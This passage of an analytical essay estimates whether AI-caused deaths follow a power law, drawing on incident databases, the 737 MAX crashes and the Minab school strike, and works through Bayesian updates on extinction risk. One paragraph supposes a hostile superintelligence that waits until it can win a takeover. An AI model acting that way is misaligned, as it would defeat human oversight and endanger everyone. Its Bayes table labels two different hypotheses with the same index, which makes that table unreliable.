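| 800 million | 10 percent | 4.0 | 0.25 | 78 percent |
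| 80 million | 1 percent | 16 | 0.98 | 37 percent |
| 8 million | 0.1 percent | 63 | 3.9 | 2 percent |
| 8,000 | one in a million | 3,981 | 246 | practically zero |
| 100 | one in 80 million | 55,190 | about 3,400 | practically zero |

If these events came at a steady rate, AI would kill at least 8,000 people in a single event about every two weeks, and at least 100 people nearly every day. A heavier tail implies fewer such events. With an index of 0.35, near the bottom of the range for wars, AI would cause an average of only 0.7 events in ten years that killed at least 8 million people, and about 8 that killed at least 8,000.

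### Deaths attributed to AI so far

Nothing like this has happened. In *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three public databases for incidents in which AI killed or nearly killed someone. The largest group was over 50 incidents with robots, but many ran on ordinary programming or had a human operator. Well over 30 incidents were fatal accidents with self-driving or partly self-driving cars, mostly Teslas, and it was often unclear whether Autopilot was on. About 15 more were military, and in almost all of those a person made the decision to attack.

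The deadliest events in which an AI system allegedly flew the aircraft or picked the target killed hundreds of people. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 189 and 157 people, after flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The OECD's *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020) counts the crashes as an AI incident because the software "makes automated decisions based on sensor data", a criterion broad enough to include a thermostat. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 3* notes that it is unclear whether the software used machine learning or only sophisticated rules.

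The databases also count the crashes differently. The AI Incident Database lists the second crash as a variant of the first, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, covers both in a separate entry, *Boeing 737 Max MCAS AI System Linked to Fatal Crashes* (2020). A researcher who downloaded these records could count one event that killed 346 people, two smaller events, or the same 346 deaths twice.

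The other candidate is a strike on 28 February 2026, when two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, and Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* gives a range of 157 to 168. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg found that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven, the US military's AI targeting system, then recommended it as a target. Bloomberg's sources said some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, but the software did not order the attack.

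Others give AI a smaller role. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. Just Security reports that a preliminary inquiry traced the error to outdated target data, and that officials called a failure of AI targeting unlikely. By late October the Pentagon had not published its findings. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which labels events automatically, has an entry that mentions more than 160 deaths in Iran from an AI error but classifies the event as a "hazard". According to the entry's explanation, which discusses a contract for detecting underwater mines, no harm has occurred.

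A looser standard of attribution would give much larger death tolls. Reason's *AI is already killing people—and governments are to blame* (2026) describes Israel's use of AI to choose targets in Gaza, in a war that has killed tens of thousands of people. Nobody has established how many of them would have lived without the software. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists the failure of Google's phone alerts, which underestimated the 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake and did not send urgent warnings to millions of people. The earthquake killed more than 50,000 people, and it is hard to say how many a warning would have saved. Counting both as AI disasters would give two events above 8,000 deaths in several years, far fewer than the power law's figure of about 25 a year.

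Incident counts are a poor measure of how often incidents happen. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, and Atherton warns that clusters among these entries partly reflect what the database's editors chose to research. Booth (2026) reports that incidents in the database rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, which could mean more harm, more AI or more reporting. These problems matter less for the largest events, since journalists would be unlikely to overlook an AI accident that killed 8,000 people.

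### Attempts to fit a curve to AI harms

Nobody appears to have published a tail index for deaths caused by AI, and the data would barely support one. Applying maximum likelihood to the two crashes and the Minab strike, with a minimum of 100 deaths, gives

k = 3 / (ln 1.89 + ln 1.57 + ln 1.57) = 1.95

The standard error is 1.1, and AI's role in all three events is in doubt.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses another measure of harm, severity ratings for about 1,500 incidents. The ratings come from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, whose *Harm Taxonomy* explains that a language model reads reports of each incident and grades the harm on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Moving up one level doesn't multiply the deaths by any fixed factor, so such ratings can't give a tail index.

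*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) graded the severity of mistakes made by 21 language models. A pure power law was not the best fit for any model. For 13, the best fit was a stretched exponential, which falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential but eventually faster than a power law. The scale had only eight levels above zero, so the result can't show how often extreme errors occur.

The closest measured index comes from hacking. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) fitted a power law to the number of victims in cyber incidents and got a density exponent of 1.74, or a tail index of 0.74. An incident ten times as large is therefore about 5.5 times as rare. (The paper writes this factor as 10^(−1.74), but its answer, 0.183, is 10^(−0.74).) An index of 0.74 is within the range for wars, but hacking rarely kills its victims. AI agents are already adding to such incidents. *AI agent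 incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report on security incidents involving AI agents, most of which caused no known real-world harm.

### Damage beyond a threshold

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* offers a possible reason for the lack of disasters so far. In its model, damage is zero or small while some quantity, such as the computing power used in training, stays below a critical threshold, but can be enormous above it. People would therefore see no run of smaller disasters to warn them before the threshold was crossed.

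Whether the damage above the threshold follows a power law is less clear than the paper suggests. Let d be the amount by which the quantity exceeds the threshold. The paper allows two relationships between d and the damage, with different consequences.

- **Damage grows with d, as d^q.** The chance of damage above y is then the chance that d exceeds a multiple of y^(1/q). In the paper's main example, the state of the system grows as the square root of d. If damage is proportional to that state and d follows an exponential curve, the chance of damage above y falls as e^(−cy²), where c is a constant. That is thinner than an exponential tail. Damage has a power-law tail only if d already has one.
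- **Damage shrinks with d, as d^(−q).** The chance of damage above y is then proportional to y^(−1/q), a genuine power law with a tail index of 1/q. But the worst disasters would come from barely crossing the threshold, which is a strange thing to assume about AI.

The proof mixes the two cases by first assuming that the d needed for damage y shrinks to zero as y grows, then deriving a formula in which that d grows. The model shows that a threshold can coexist with a power law, but gives little reason to expect one.

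### Three explanations for a quiet decade

If ten years pass without an AI disaster that kills 0.1 percent of humanity, the probability of each hypothesis should change, by Bayes' rule, in proportion to how likely it made that outcome. The table starts from equal probabilities. Its low estimate is one in a million, which is Grilo's upper limit on the chance of extinction from all causes over a decade.

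| Hypothesis | Chance of extinction in ten years | Chance of a quiet decade | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, k = 0.60 | 6 percent | 0.02 | 33 percent | 1 percent |
| All-or-nothing | 6 percent | 0.94 | 33 percent | 48 percent |
| Power law, k = 0.60 | one in a million | 0.9999 | 33 percent | 51 percent |

A quiet decade favours the all-or-nothing distribution over the dangerous power law by about 47 to 1. It favours the safe power law over the all-or-nothing distribution by only 1.06 to 1, so it would take 37 quiet decades to favour the safe power law by 10 to 1.

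Grilo and Dickens would both expect a decade without smaller AI disasters. Such a decade would refute a hypothesis neither of them believes, that AI-caused deaths follow a power law and the risk of extinction is high. It would support Grilo's claim that these two don't go together, without showing which one is wrong. Someone who had divided their confidence equally between the two hypotheses with a high extinction risk, one with a power law and one without, would end the decade just as worried about extinction as before. They would put the risk at 6 percent for the next ten years if the danger stayed the same.

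### Why silence might mean less

A defender of the dangerous power law can say that it holds only above some minimum size, as Clauset's curve for wars does. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) likewise fits a power law to power cuts only for large events. The defender needs such a limit anyway, because if the curve reached down to 8,000 deaths and the rate was steady, the chance of a year without an event of that size would be about one in 50 billion.

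If the curve starts at a higher death toll, the absence of smaller disasters doesn't count against the hypothesis, but the hypothesis becomes hard to test. The chance of a decade without any event on the curve is 37 percent if the curve starts at 1 percent of humanity, and 78 percent if it starts at 10 percent. In the second case, people could wait a very long time before they had much evidence against the hypothesis.

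The other reply is that today's systems are the wrong ones to count. Suppose that superintelligent AI causes disasters along a power law and weaker AI causes no large ones. Dickens gave superintelligence a 20 percent chance of arriving within the decade. In the other 80 percent of cases, the decade would pass without a large AI disaster. The likelihood of such a decade is then about 0.80 rather than 0.02, so it would mostly show that superintelligence hadn't arrived and would hardly count against the power law.

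Under the same assumption, seeing no smaller disasters after superintelligence arrives would be very informative, though it might then be too late to use the information. Dickens's 30 percent chance of extinction corresponds to an expected 0.357 extinction-level disasters, and multiplying by 63 gives an expected 22.5 disasters that kill at least 8 million people. The chance of seeing none is about one in 6 billion, compared with 70 percent under the all-or-nothing distribution.

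The two years since Dickens and Grilo's exchange are much weaker evidence. Even under the dangerous power law with a steady rate, there was a 46 percent chance of getting through them without a disaster that killed 8 million people. If most of the danger comes late in the decade, that chance was higher.

### What a mid-sized disaster would show

An AI disaster that killed 8 million people would be strong evidence against both the safe power law and the strict all-or-nothing distribution. Such an event has a chance of about 6 in 100,000 per decade under the safe power law, but is almost certain under the dangerous one. Under the all-or-nothing distribution, AI can't kill that many people without killing everyone.

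The disaster would still be weak evidence about the chance of extinction, because power laws with different indexes could explain it. If AI disasters of at least that size happen once a decade, an index of 0.60 gives a 1.6 percent chance of extinction in ten years. The superforecasters' index for nuclear war, 1.73, gives about 6 in a million. To choose between the indexes, forecasters would need data from several more disasters, or a good understanding of why the first one didn't kill more people.

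The cause of a smaller AI disaster would matter more than its death toll. A failed takeover attempt would count against Yudkowsky's view of superintelligence, since he expects a hostile AI to wait until it can win, but a pandemic that someone engineered with help from a weaker AI wouldn't. People might not agree on the cause, though. Investigators of the Minab strike knew the place and the weapon and had a list of victims, yet AI's role was still in dispute eight months later. It could be far harder to tell how much a chatbot had helped someone design a virus.

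### Whether people would act on the warning

Under the dangerous power law, the first disaster to kill at least 8 million people would come after about two and a half years on average. It would have a 1.6 percent chance of killing everyone, so there would almost certainly be survivors who could take precautions. If they cut the rate of all later disasters by 90 percent, the remaining years would add about 0.5 percentage points to the risk of extinction, bringing it to about 2 percent instead of 6. Under the all-or-nothing distribution, there would be no smaller disaster to learn from, so the risk would stay at 6 percent unless people took precautions without one.

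Past responses have been mixed. After the 737 MAX crashes, regulators demanded design changes and extensive tests before the aircraft could fly again. After Minab, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), but also expanded its use of AI to check intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the Pentagon also announced a new programme for AI agents. Checking intelligence with AI might well catch an outdated record, but it also makes the military more dependent on AI. Marcus complained in September 2026 that the US government had done nothing about the incidents with AI agents. Governments would presumably react more strongly to 8 million deaths than to incidents that mostly did no known harm.

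In Manifold's market *Will there be more than 1 year of more than 100 attributable deaths*, traders bet on whether there will be a warning, in that AI agents will have killed 100 people more than a year before some event kills a billion. The price implied an 87 percent chance, but apparently only five people had traded. Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked whether a hundred deaths from medical errors by AI would count. The market's creator leaned towards no, because people currently take responsibility for such errors.

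The 87 percent wouldn't distinguish between the hypotheses even with thousands of traders. A power law with an index of 0.60 gives about 16,000 events with at least 100 deaths for every one with at least a billion, so it makes a warning nearly certain. But people who expect a superintelligence to kill everyone or no one can also expect weaker systems to kill 100 people first, a few at a time. Bensinger suggested asking whether a single dramatic disaster will kill at least 100 people before AI can do all the main kinds of scientific work in a field such as physics. He also offered a version with a deadline two years after that point, although he thought that deadline was at least ten years too late for a warning.
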